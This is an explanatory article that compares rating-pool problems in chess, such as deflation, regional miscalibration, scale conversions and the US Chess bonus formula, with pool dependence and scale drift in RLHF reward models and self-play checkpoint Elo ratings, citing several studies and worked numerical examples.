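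Bodek tested the idea on American school championships from 2004 to 2018, where children who had earned their ratings near home met opponents from across the country. He had 6,383 games from the elementary school event and 3,524 from the junior high event. In both age groups, players from the region around Texas scored 10 to 11 percentage points less than their ratings predicted, a gap of roughly 75 rating points. In 113 games against children from the South Atlantic states, they scored 39% instead of the expected 53%.

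Results differed from expectation at the 5% level in 11 of the 28 pairs of regions with more than 50 elementary school games between them, while chance alone would produce one or two. The tests are not independent, since one badly calibrated region affects every pair it belongs to, so Bodek's estimate of about four in a billion for the probability of this many false alarms overstates the certainty. The agreement between the age groups is more convincing, because all nine regional deviations had the same sign in both.

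Children from the Pacific states did better than predicted in the elementary school event, but this difference disappeared when Bodek excluded Washington. Organisers there did not submit many local tournaments to the national system, so the children's national ratings did not reflect the improvement they had made in those games.

### A yardstick from outside the pool

If hardly anyone plays across a border, there are too few cross-border results to measure the gap between the rating scales on either side. Regan and colleagues instead compared the Canadian and FIDE scales using their intrinsic ratings, which are based on the quality of a player's moves. They analysed 624 games from the 2011 Canadian Open. The 115 participants with FIDE ratings averaged 2139 on FIDE's list, 2211 on the Canadian list and 2203 on the intrinsic scale. By that measure, FIDE ratings were about 64 points too low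 and the Canadian ones about right.

The intrinsic ratings of single players in one tournament are very noisy, and even the average has a standard error of about 32 points. However, the method tends to underestimate players rated about 2000, so it may understate the deficit for weaker players. *Toronto International IPRs*, a forum post in which Regan analysed 56 more games, again put the deficit at over 50 points. Regan and colleagues cite the common explanation that Canadians have few chances to play in FIDE-rated events. Like the children from Washington, they improve mostly in games that the wider list does not include.

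### Grandmasters as a separate pool

Grandmasters play mostly one another, which delays deflation among them but doesn't prevent it. In October 2023 Sonas wrote that deflation had almost certainly reached the top 1,000 players, whose ratings went down to slightly below 2500. He added that a correction limited to players below 2000 would also take time to reach the top players. Regan, in the interview with Krunic, guessed that the effect at the top was 25 to 50 points, which is hard to measure because it is close to the normal uncertainty of a rating.

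The protection also depends on the kind of event. Invitational tournaments bring together players of similar strength, while open tournaments pair grandmasters with underrated juniors. Krunic mentions a player rated above 2700 who withdrew from an open event with four points from five games because he expected to lose rating points even if he won the rest. Regan leaves for further study whether open events already lowered elite players' ratings before 2020. Inactive players avoid the loss altogether. In feedback that Sonas reprinted, the English grandmaster Keith Arkell complained that inactive players rated 2500 could be weaker than active ones rated 2400.

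### Weak links between answers

In reward modelling, even answers to the same prompt can fall into groups that are rarely compared with each other. Suppose half the answers are short and half are long, and judges nearly always see two short ones or two long ones. The comparisons then rank the answers within each group but barely determine the difference in score between the groups.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, define a measure of such links, which they call connectivity. Take two candidate reward models and let h(y) be the difference between their scores for answer y. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all pairs of candidates, of

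(average of [h(y) − h(y′)]² over the compared pairs) / (variance of h over the answers of interest)

When connectivity is low, two reward models can score the answers of interest very differently and still predict nearly the same verdicts on the pairs that judges saw. Suppose the two models' scores differ by one unit on every long answer and are otherwise the same. The numerator is then the share of comparisons that pair a long answer with a short one, and the denominator is ¼, so connectivity is at most four times that share. If 20% of comparisons pair long with short, connectivity is at most 0.8; if 1% do, it is at most 0.04.

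Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in score differences. The limit is inversely proportional to connectivity and roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If connectivity falls to a twentieth, the same guarantee can therefore require 400 times as many comparisons. A reward model has one advantage over a chess federation, because it may have learned from other prompts how long answers compare with short ones.

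### When no scores fit

Scores also depend on the pool when the true win rates do not fit the Bradley-Terry model, even with unlimited comparisons. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. The order is consistent, but the model cannot match all three rates. A 90% win rate is odds of nine to one, which gives a score difference of ln 9 = 2.20. If judges compare only the neighbouring pairs, the fitted model puts A 4.39 above C and predicts that A beats C 98.8% of the time. If they compare only A with C, the difference is ln 1.5 = 0.41 and the prediction is 60%. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the model predicts 68% for each neighbouring pair and 82% for A against C, none of which matches the true rate.

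Now suppose a policy writes the answers, so the mix of pairs depends on how often it writes each answer. It starts by writing C 80% of the time and A and B 10% each, and training could move it first to B and then to A. The table gives the best-fitting scores for each mix, with C's score set to zero.

| Policy writes 80% | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
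| C | 0.73 | 1.55 | 0 | 30% | 83% | 67% |
| B | 3.53 | 1.76 | 0 | 85% | 85% | 97% |
| A | 0.73 | −0.83 | 0 | 83% | 30% | 67% |
| True win rates | – | – | – | 90% | 90% | 60% |

At the start, B gets the highest score because nearly every opponent is C, and B beats C more often than A does. These scores are a fair guide for the first steps of training, since replacing C with B wins more comparisons than replacing it with A. But a developer who keeps them will train the policy to write mostly B, which loses to A nine times in ten. Once B is common, refitting the scores would put A far ahead, and further training would shift the policy to A. The first reward model was as good as a Bradley-Terry model could be for the answers the policy wrote at the start.

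### The sampling-distribution theorem

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this happens whenever the Bradley-Terry model does not fit. Consider one prompt with a finite set of answers. Let P(y ≻ z) be the true probability that a judge prefers y to z. The policy π gives every answer some probability, and judges compare pairs drawn independently from it. With unlimited data, fitting the model means choosing the scores r that maximise

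L(r) = Σ_y Σ_z π(y) π(z) P(y ≻ z) ln σ(r(y) − r(z))

The proof begins with the slope of L when only the score of one answer, y, changes. It is

π(y) × [ P(y ≻ π) − P_r(y ≻ π) ]

where P(y ≻ π) is the true average win rate of y against answers drawn from π, and P_r(y ≻ π) is the win rate that the scores predict. This is Elo's S − E, averaged over opponents. At the best fit every slope is zero, so the fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the mix exactly, even if they are wrong about every single pair.

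Next, suppose the best fit for π is wrong about some pair, y and z. Construct a new policy π′ that writes z half the time and otherwise does what π did. The win rate of y against π′ is then

½ × (win rate against π) + ½ × (win rate against z)

and this holds for the true preferences as well as for the predictions of the old fit. The old fit has the first win rate right, by the previous step, and the second one wrong, by assumption. Its prediction for y against π′ is therefore wrong. But the best fit for π′ must get that win rate right, so it cannot have the same score differences as the old one.

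Munos and colleagues state the theorem for the difference between y and z, but they prove only that the difference between y and some answer, not necessarily z, changes. That is enough to show that the two reward models differ.

An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so the best fit always ranks answers by their average win rate against the mix. When the policy writes mostly C, these rates are 78% for B, 62% for A and 45% for C.

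Elo ratings settle by the same rule, so a chess player's rating depends on which opponents they face. In games from before FIDE's reform, players rated 200 points above their opponents scored 68%, which is what the Elo formula predicts for a 131-point lead. If someone who plays like a typical 1800 player meets only opponents rated 1600 and scores 68%, her rating settles at 1731. If she meets only opponents rated 2000 and scores 32%, it settles at 1869.

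### Preferences that run in a circle

Average preferences can also form a circle, even if every judge is consistent. Munos and colleagues give an example with three judges and three answers, which amounts to the following rankings:

- Judge 1 prefers Z to X and X to Y.
- Judge 2 prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- Judge 3 prefers X to Y and Y to Z.

Two of the three judges prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the policy writes mostly X, the best-fitting reward model ranks Z first. If the policy then moves to Z, a refitted model ranks Y first, and once the policy moves to Y, the next one ranks X first. Refitting could therefore keep the policy cycling through the three answers, whereas in the earlier example with A, B and C it led the policy to the best answer.

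Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers as input and estimates the probability that a judge prefers the first. Such a model can represent circular preferences, and it depends much less on the sampling mix because its input includes the opposing answer. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. This policy always writes A when the answers are A, B and C, and writes X, Y and Z equally often when the preferences are circular.

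A preference model gives no score until somebody supplies an opponent, so the developer still has to decide whom to compare with whom. One algorithm draws the opponent from a blend of the current policy and the initial one. The developer makes this choice openly, whereas in a reward model the opponent is an unstated average over old training data. A preference model can still be wrong about pairs unlike those in its finite training data.

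### What the fit recovers

Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of errors, one for each pair of answers. Each error is the KL divergence between the true win probability and the predicted one, and each weight is how often the pair appears in the data. Fitting therefore finds the Bradley-Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true win probabilities, with the most weight on the pairs that judges saw most often.

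If true scores exist and the network can represent them, those scores make the error zero for every pair, so the weights on the pairs do not matter. With unlimited data, training then recovers the right probability for every pair that appears. This second kind of pool dependence therefore arises only when the model is misspecified.

Pukdee and colleagues also find that the Bradley-Terry model is guaranteed to fit when the winning and losing answers are drawn independently for each prompt. Developers who make the winner by editing the loser break this condition, so the model may not fit their data.

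In a simulation, some reward models were trained on preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model and others on altered preferences that do not. With 128 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.9 percentage points for the preferences that fit and 10.2 for the altered ones. With 131,072 comparisons, these errors fell to 2.8 and 6.6 points. By then the scores were about equally close to their targets in both cases, so most of the remaining difference comes from patterns in the altered preferences that no set of scores can express.

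### Correcting for a policy that has moved

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this reasoning to training. Judges compare answers from the initial policy, so as data accumulates, the reward model approaches the best fit for those answers. Once training has changed the policy, the developer needs the best fit for the new policy's answers. The two fits generally differ if no setting of the network reproduces human preferences exactly. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent, because it approaches the wrong target however much data the developer collects.

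Their remedy is to reweight the old comparisons, so that pairs the current policy would often produce count more and other pairs count less. The weight of a comparison between answers y and z is

w = [ π_now(y) × π_now(z) ] / [ π_old(y) × π_old(z) ]

The weight does not depend on the judges' verdicts, because a judge's preference between two texts does not depend on which policy produced them. The weighted loss, averaged over the old data, equals the ordinary loss on new data, so the correction needs no new answers or verdicts.

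When a policy has moved from 80% C to 80% A, each comparison of A with B gets a weight of 8, each comparison of A with C gets 1, and each comparison of B with C gets ⅛. Fitting the old data with these weights gives the scores in row A of the table above.

Weighting the comparisons increases the variance of the scores. In 1,000 pairs from the old policy, about 20 compare A with B, 160 compare A with C, and 160 compare B with C, while the rest contain the same answer twice. After weighting, the 20 comparisons of A with B carry nearly half of the weight, and by a standard formula the 340 useful comparisons provide only as much information as about 80 equally weighted ones. A few unusual verdicts on A and B could therefore change the scores noticeably.

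The problem is far worse for real answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its many words. If a policy becomes 2% more likely to choose each of 200 words, the probability of the whole answer rises by a factor of 52. A pair of such answers gets a weight of about 2,750. Ackermann and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of the corrected fit, and this limit grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

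They therefore flattened the weights in their language model experiments by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of 2,750 into 1.008 and a weight of a billion into 1.02. The procedure they tested is thus much closer to unweighted fitting than the theory suggests.

### Measured gains

Ackermann and colleagues trained policies to summarise posts and to answer chatbot questions, using a large reward model as the gold standard. They refitted their own reward model with weights after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit they also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the initial one. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers.

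| Task and model | Standard training | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

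The gains were large for summaries and small for the chatbot. The win rate also rose, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as the judge.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the new KL penalty. In a separate comparison on summaries, standard training reached 59.6%. Changing only the penalty's reference point raised this to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The weighted refits added about one to four percentage points. But Ackermann and colleagues ran each setting once, and repeated runs of the same method in the main experiment had a standard deviation of two to three points, so the contribution of the weights could be close to zero.

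A small artificial task gives the theory clearer support. Each answer was a point in a plane, the reward model had only four hidden units, and the weights were not flattened. Standard training improved the policy at first and then made it worse as the reward model lost accuracy. With two weighted refits, the policy came close to the optimum. The correction should help most in conditions like these, because the network is too small to fit the whole plane and the weights are easy to compute.

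### Would a better reward model be enough?

Unlike a network with four units, a large reward model for language trained on a broad range of answers may represent the true scores well everywhere, in which case a single fit works for every policy. The theorem allows this, since it applies only where the fit is wrong. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models and more comparisons delayed overoptimization.

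However, a larger network removes only one kind of misspecification. It would not have helped in the example with A, B and C, where every answer already had its own freely adjustable score. Only a model that compares answers directly could reproduce those win rates. The example is deliberately extreme, and how often real preferences depart this far from the Bradley-Terry model is an empirical question.

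Limited data create a similar problem even if true scores exist and the network can represent them. The guarantee of recovering those scores covers only pairs that appear in the data, so a reward model trained on a finite sample must extrapolate to the rest. Pukdee and colleagues show how much the choice of data can matter. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets and tested every model on comparisons from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, which covers general instructions.

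| Training data | Connectivity to the test answers (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that emphasise safety had the weakest links to the test answers and gave the lowest accuracy. SHP had the strongest links but came second in accuracy, so links alone do not explain the results. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its reward model learning smaller score differences. Four datasets are also too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in other ways, such as who judged the answers. But with the same method and number of comparisons, accuracy fell by up to eight percentage points when the training pool did not match the test pool.

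Reweighting does little to make up for missing data. A language model in principle gives every possible text some probability, so the weights always exist. But if the initial policy wrote a certain kind of answer once in a billion times, 100,000 comparisons will almost certainly contain no example of it to reweight. Ackermann and colleagues' method also requires the probability of each answer under the policy that wrote it, which developers often don't know when the comparisons come from several sources. Collecting new verdicts on the current policy's answers would avoid both problems, but developers would have to pay the judges again.

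## Comparing scores across checkpoints and retrained reward models

Developers who collect new verdicts during training must still relate them to the earlier ones. Some rate each checkpoint against the one before it and add up the gains. Others refit the reward model on new comparisons and continue training with it. With either method, scores from different stages may not share a scale, even though they look as if they do.

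### Adding up small wins

Suppose ten checkpoints in a row each score 60% against their predecessor. A 60% score corresponds to a lead of 70.4 Elo points, so the rating rises by 704 points over the ten steps. The Elo formula predicts that the last checkpoint will score 98% against the original. If it scores only 90% when the two play each other, the gap is 382 points, and adding up the steps has overstated the progress by 322 points.

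Most of the discrepancy must have a systematic cause, because it is more than five times the standard error of the total. With 400 games per step, each gain has a standard error of about 18 points. The errors are independent, so the total over ten steps has a standard error of 18 × √10, or about 57 points.

When the steps are small, however, chance alone can make a chart useless. Borrmann (2018), in *Self Elo*, simulated this for Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that volunteers trained by self-play, in which a network learns from games against itself. The project compared each new network only with the previous one. Borrmann assumed that every network was one point stronger than the last, each match had 450 games, and 40% of games were draws. Each step then has a standard error of about 13 points. After 100 networks, the accumulated standard error is about 127 points, more than the real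 gain of 100. Roughly one chart in five would end lower than it began.

### An unchanged network that gained 1,184 points

Leela Zero, a similar volunteer project for the game of Go, promoted a new network only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current best one. This rule is called gating. The newcomer's rating came from the same match. In 2018 the project also tested several of its networks against ELF, a Go network from outside the project that never changed. A forum user called Uberdude listed the results in reply to chut, in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*

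| Date in 2018 | Leela Zero's rating | ELF's score against it | ELF's resulting rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 10,730 | 93% | 11,198 |
| 20 May | 11,185 | 90% | 11,560 |
| 30 July | 11,844 | 79.5% | 12,080 |
| 25 August | 12,236 | 69.7% | 12,382 |

ELF gained 1,184 points in less than four months without any change to the network. Leela Zero gained 1,506 points over the same period, but its deficit against ELF shrank only from 468 points to 146. By this measure, about a fifth of Leela Zero's gain, or 322 points, was real. In Borrmann's thread, a user called Andreas estimated Leela Zero's inflation at a factor of about three instead of five.

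Results against a single opponent can be misleading. Bill Spight, another participant in the Go discussion, suggested that successive Leela Zero networks may have shared weaknesses that ELF could exploit, so they might have improved more against other opponents. But Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, found large inflation with a broader set of opponents. They trained a network to play Go on a small board and used the same 55% rule. After 56 promotions, the gains measured in its gating matches added up to a rating of 4,720, with random play at zero. They then tested it against networks from SAI, a related program whose developers had used a better rating method. On SAI's scale, which also starts at random play, the network's rating was only about 2,950.

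### Why the steps add up to too much

Gating inflates ratings because it selects lucky results. A participant in the Leela Zero discussion calculated that a new network exactly as strong as the old one still wins at least 55% of 400 games about once in 39 attempts. Its rating then rises by at least 35 points, and by about 40 on average. If a project tested 390 such networks, about ten would pass, and the rating would rise by about 400 points without any improvement in play. Picking the answer with the highest noisy reward score has the same effect. In the experiment by Pasqualini and colleagues, the excess works out at about 32 points per promotion, so lucky matches could account for much of it.

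Self-play can also make a network particularly good at beating its own predecessors. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, said this of AlphaGo in an online question session that pookpooi quotes in *AlphaGo second paper released*. *ShuttleArena* (2026), which trained policies to play simulated badminton, found that later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, but not always. A policy can do well against recent opponents and still be vulnerable to an older style. The Bradley-Terry model does not fit such results, so the total along a chain of matches can be wrong however many games each match has.

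With language models, the total can also be wrong because the tasks change. Suppose visitors to a public arena ask only everyday questions in the first year and only programming questions in the second. In the first year, model B beats model A 70% of the time, which puts B 147 points above A. The operators then retire A, which is as good as B at programming. In the second year, the new model C beats B 70% of the time, which puts C 147 points above B, although the two are equal on everyday questions. Adding the two gaps puts C 294 points above A, which predicts a win rate of 84%. But C would beat A only 70% of the time on either kind of question, so the real lead is 147 points.

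Fitting all the votes at once would not correct this, because no vote compared A and C directly. A developer who changes the test prompts halfway through a series of checkpoints could make the same mistake.

### More links between versions

Rating systems can reduce the inflation by comparing each version with many others. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) matched each network with those 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations away. Some networks also played a panel of 16 others or networks from a separate training run. Morandin and colleagues fitted all the ratings together, using about 1,000 networks and 13,000 pairings. The longer links limit the inflation because the ratings must fit results between networks 12 generations apart as well as results between consecutive ones. Even so, the newest networks' ratings seemed too high, possibly because most of their opponents were weaker.

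According to the training website of KataGo (2026), an open-source Go program, its ratings are based on more than 2.1 million games between varied networks but may still be mildly inflated, since the networks play only one another. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a tournament between checkpoints of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The tournament also included an established program with a public rating.

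When all the ratings are fitted together, new entrants can change old ratings. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the Elo ratings of unchanged game-playing agents could vary significantly when the set of agents changed, even when one agent's rating was held fixed. The ratings in a chart made midway through training may therefore differ from those in a later chart of the same checkpoints.

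### What a near-certain win leaves open

Instead of relying on a chain, a developer can match the latest checkpoint directly with the first. This works well if the gap is moderate. In the ten-step example, a single match of 400 games gives the 382-point gap with a standard error of 29 points, while the chain needs 4,000 games and has a standard error of 56. But the wider the gap, the less each game reveals about it:

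| Score in 400 games | Elo gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 18 |
| 90% | 382 | 29 |
| 98% | 676 | 62 |
| 99.5% | 919 | 123 |
| 100% | no finite value | – |

A score of 99.5% means two losses in 400 games, and a third loss would lower the estimate by about 70 points.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from self-play, won 100 games to 0 against the earlier AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). This result implies, with 95% confidence, a lead of at least about 600 rating points, but it sets no upper limit. Google DeepMind (2017) rated AlphaGo Zero above 5,000 and the earlier version at about 3,700. Measuring a gap that large requires opponents of intermediate strength, because a perfect score would be likely with a gap of either 1,300 or 3,000 points. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on the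 computer game StarCraft II, recommends adding reference opponents once an agent wins every game against the existing ones.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates the rating of one version of AlphaZero on a scale for human professionals. It gets 3,813, 3,419 or 3,174, depending on how it links the programs to human players. These estimates put AlphaZero between 32 and 671 points below the top human, who had 3,845. One of the links spans 1,868 points, a gap at which the weaker side would win about one game in 47,000.

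Games against a weak opponent also don't reliably show which of two strong checkpoints is better. Suppose checkpoint X beats an old version in 99% of 400 games and checkpoint Y beats it in 98% of another 400. X then appears 122 points stronger than Y, but the standard error of this difference is 107 points.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the same percentages to show that a preference model's predictions can be very sensitive to small errors. The correct prediction is that X beats Y 67% of the time. If the model learns X's win rate as 98.01% instead of 99%, it predicts an even contest. If it learns 99.99%, it predicts that X wins 99.5% of the time. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.)

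Opponents of similar strength give more information per game, but a small improvement still takes many games to detect. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested late checkpoints of a chess network in 100 games each against a suitably weakened version of the program Stockfish. Checkpoint 1020's rating was 16 points higher than checkpoint 900's with 64 searches per move, but 52 points lower with 400. Each rating has a standard error of almost 30 points, so both differences could be due to chance.

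### Why a refitted score starts a new scale

When a developer refits a reward model on new comparisons, nothing ties the new scores to the old ones. The Bradley-Terry model allows any constant to be added to all the scores for a prompt, so each fit can settle on different constants. The unit can also change. A one-unit lead should always mean a 73% chance of winning, but how often the better answer wins depends on the judges. If careful judges choose the better of two answers 88% of the time, the fitted gap is 2.0, but if hurried judges choose it only 73% of the time, the gap between the same answers is 1.0.

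Suppose the reward model from round one scores three answers to a prompt 0, 1 and 2, and the model from round three scores them 1, 3 and 5. Both models rank the answers in the same order. But a score of 2.0 in round three is halfway between the scores of the two weakest answers, so it corresponds to 0.5 in round one. A developer who saw an average of 2.0 in both rounds might think quality had stayed the same, although it had fallen by 1.5 units on the round-one scale. The gaps between scores have also doubled, which has the same effect on training as halving beta.

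### Four rounds of retraining

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well repeatedly refitting the reward model prevents overoptimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They credit this procedure to Bai and colleagues (2022), who introduced it partly because the reward model had seen too few high-quality answers to score them reliably.

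In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. A small proxy reward model with 70 million parameters learned from these choices. It always started from the same pretrained network with a new, random output layer, so no round inherited the previous scale. A policy with 410 million parameters then trained against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds and repeated nearly every setting eight times. They varied three parts of the procedure:

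| Part of the procedure | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the new reward model | latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | pooling was best |
| Reward for the policy | latest model, mean of all models, lowest score from any model, or a model with averaged weights | little difference with the small models |
| Starting point of the policy | original policy, a blend, or the policy from the previous round | the original policy was most reliable |

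In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the original policy exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, whichever comparisons the reward model had used. One version used only the latest 1,000 comparisons, no more than in the first round, so new comparisons on the current policy's answers helped even without increasing the amount of data.

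Pooling improved the gold score further, mostly at divergences between 50 and 200. But by the fourth round the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons, four times as many as the others, and the extra data may entirely explain its advantage. The first round may also have been easy to improve on, since its 1,000 comparisons were fewer than Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance. The gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every version.

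Restarting from the original policy probably works well with pooled data because the comparisons then include answers like those the policy writes throughout training, from its first answers to those it writes after much optimization. Policies that continued from the previous round did worse. They overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and their mean gold score never exceeded zero in the last two rounds. Retraining the reward model made the scores more accurate, but these policies kept behaviour they had learned from the earlier reward models. Blending the old and new starting points gave steady improvement on average, but it did not fix the most badly overoptimized runs.

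The reward models from different rounds do not share a scale, which matters when a developer combines their scores. Wolf and colleagues' formulas take the mean or the minimum without rescaling. If one model scored every answer three points lower than the others, the minimum would nearly always be that model's score. A model whose scores are more spread out has more influence on the mean. With 70-million-parameter reward models, neither method clearly beat using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both came close to the results of pooling by the fourth round. Mismatched scales may have worsened the results for the smaller models, but the experiment did not test this.

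Wolf and colleagues compared a proxy with the gold model by rescaling both sets of scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then measuring how far the two distributions differed. Rescaling removes a shift or stretch common to all the scores, but not a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. Comparing distributions also ignores which answer received which score. If the gold scores were spread symmetrically around zero, a proxy that reversed the sign of every score would produce the same distribution. The gold scores of the trained policies are therefore better evidence of improvement. A developer also cannot track progress by rescaling each checkpoint's scores separately, because every checkpoint would then average zero.

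Repeated refitting is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model performatively stable if training a policy against it and then refitting it on that policy's answers leaves the reward model unchanged. An existing theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. Training with PPO generally does not satisfy this condition.

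### Adapting a reward model without new verdicts

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a method called DIAL that adapts the reward model to the current policy using only the old comparisons and a set of new answers that nobody has judged. The network has one output for the reward score and another, called the critic, that learns to separate the old answers from the new ones. The rest of the network learns to make them harder to separate while still predicting the judges' verdicts in the old comparisons. Ideally, the network stops relying on features that only show which policy wrote an answer and keeps those that matter to judges.

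Wu and Choudhury tested this on 227 borderline prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, which the policy should answer even though it sounds violent. Other prompts called for a refusal. Another language model checked whether the policy had complied or refused. After each of 20 passes of PPO, the policy wrote one answer to every prompt and DIAL adapted the reward model to these answers. Averaged over three runs, the policy improved faster with DIAL than with a frozen reward model and did better on held-out prompts. Wu and Choudhury did not test a version with new verdicts, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit of new verdicts DIAL can replace.

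In a separate test without policy training, DIAL used only ten labelled comparisons from a safety dataset and many unlabelled answers to raise the reward model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%.

Making old and new answers indistinguishable to the network can cause errors if the policy has improved. Suppose half of the old answers were good and 90% of the new ones are. To make the two groups indistinguishable, the network must represent many good new answers the same way as bad old ones. The two groups would also get the same average score, so a chart of average reward would stay flat despite the improvement.

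Wu and Choudhury prove that the reward model's error on the new answers is at most its error on the old ones plus a term that grows with the distance between the two groups. In effect, the proof assumes that judges would rank the new answers the same way as the old answers they resemble. This assumption may fail for the answers that overoptimization produces, because an invented citation can closely resemble a real one.

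### A faulty conversion between chess scales

Chess federations also have to convert ratings after a scale changes. US Chess, the American federation, uses a player's FIDE rating to calculate a first American rating. In March 2024, when FIDE rescaled its list, US Chess introduced a new conversion formula. It contained an error, which Glickman (2025), in *Ratings Committee Report*, describes. Players with FIDE ratings below 2000 typically received American ratings about 200 points too high. The corrected formula for adults is

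US rating = 1.5667 × FIDE rating − 1073, for FIDE ratings up to 2000

US rating = 1.02 × FIDE rating + 20, for FIDE ratings above 2000

An adult with a FIDE rating of 1700 now starts at about 1590. FIDE's compression had turned every 100 points below 2000 into 60. The adult formula largely undoes this, because its slope of 1.5667 in that range turns those 60 points into 94. Juniors have a separate formula, which gives 1700 for the same FIDE rating, presumably because they tend to be stronger than their ratings.

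Some of the newcomers' surplus points had already passed to their opponents, so correcting only the newcomers' ratings would not have been enough. Because US Chess had kept the results, it was able to apply the new formula retroactively from 1 March 2024 and recalculate the ratings. A developer who finds a similar error can rescore the saved answers, but the policy has already trained on the wrong scores, so the developer may have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

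A formula cannot undo some changes of scale. At the start of 2025, the Canadian federation gave its players two points for every game they had played since 2016, up to a cap. If two players both had 1500 points, but one had played 80 games and the other 20, they would now have 1660 and 1540. The revised conversion that Glickman reports would give them American ratings of about 1485 and 1321. Unless the more active player was stronger, the conversion carries the difference in bonuses over to the American list.

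A refitted reward model can similarly give different scores to two answers that the old model scored the same. A developer can estimate the average relation between the old and new scales by scoring a sample of answers with both models. But to compare particular answers from different rounds, the developer has to score all of them with the same model.

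## Anchoring a scale

Two rating lists are easy to compare if something on both has stayed the same. An anchor is a competitor, answer or group whose score somebody holds fixed, or steers towards a target, so that the scale keeps its meaning.

A computer program makes a simple anchor because its playing strength stays the same as long as its settings and hardware do. The Leela Zero project played matches against one such program, ELF. If the project had held ELF's rating fixed instead of letting it rise, those matches would have kept most of the inflation out of the project's own ratings.

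Human players' strength changes, so a chess federation cannot use one player as a fixed anchor. It can watch a group whose average strength should stay about the same, and add points to the pool when the group's average rating falls. It can also check ratings against a measure that does not come from game results, such as Regan and colleagues' computer analysis of moves. Reward modelling has counterparts to all of these methods.

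### The US Chess bonus

American ratings deflated from the mid-1990s to 2000. US Chess blamed the many schoolchildren who improved faster than their ratings did. It had also lowered its rating floors by 100 points. A floor stops a player's rating from falling below a set level, so when a player at the floor loses, the opponent gains points but the player loses none. With lower floors, fewer points entered the system this way. In 2001 the federation introduced a new system with a bonus for unusually good results. Its ratings committee has since tried to bring ratings back to their level at the end of 1997 and keep them there.

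Glickman and Doan (2025), in *The US Chess Rating system*, give the current formula for players with more than eight earlier games:

new rating = R + K(S − E) + max(0, K(S − E) − B√m)

Here R is the rating before the event, m the number of games, S the player's total score and E the total expected score. The last term, the bonus, is zero unless the ordinary gain exceeds the threshold B√m, and every point of gain above the threshold counts double. The committee controls how many points enter the pool by changing B. Three-game events use the threshold for four games. K is 800/(N′ + m), where N′ is the number of earlier games up to a limit. The limit is 20 for a player rated 1700 and 50 for players above 2355, so weaker players have larger K-factors. Players who meet the same opponent too often in an event get no bonus, which makes it harder for two friends to create points by playing each other.

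Suppose a player rated 1700 with at least 20 earlier games scores 4 out of 5 against opponents also rated 1700. Her expected score is 2.5 and her K-factor is 800/25 = 32, so her ordinary gain is 48 points. With B at 10, the threshold is 10√5 = 22.4 and the bonus is 48 − 22.4 = 25.6. The bonus would be 16.7 with B at 14 and 34.6 with B at 6.

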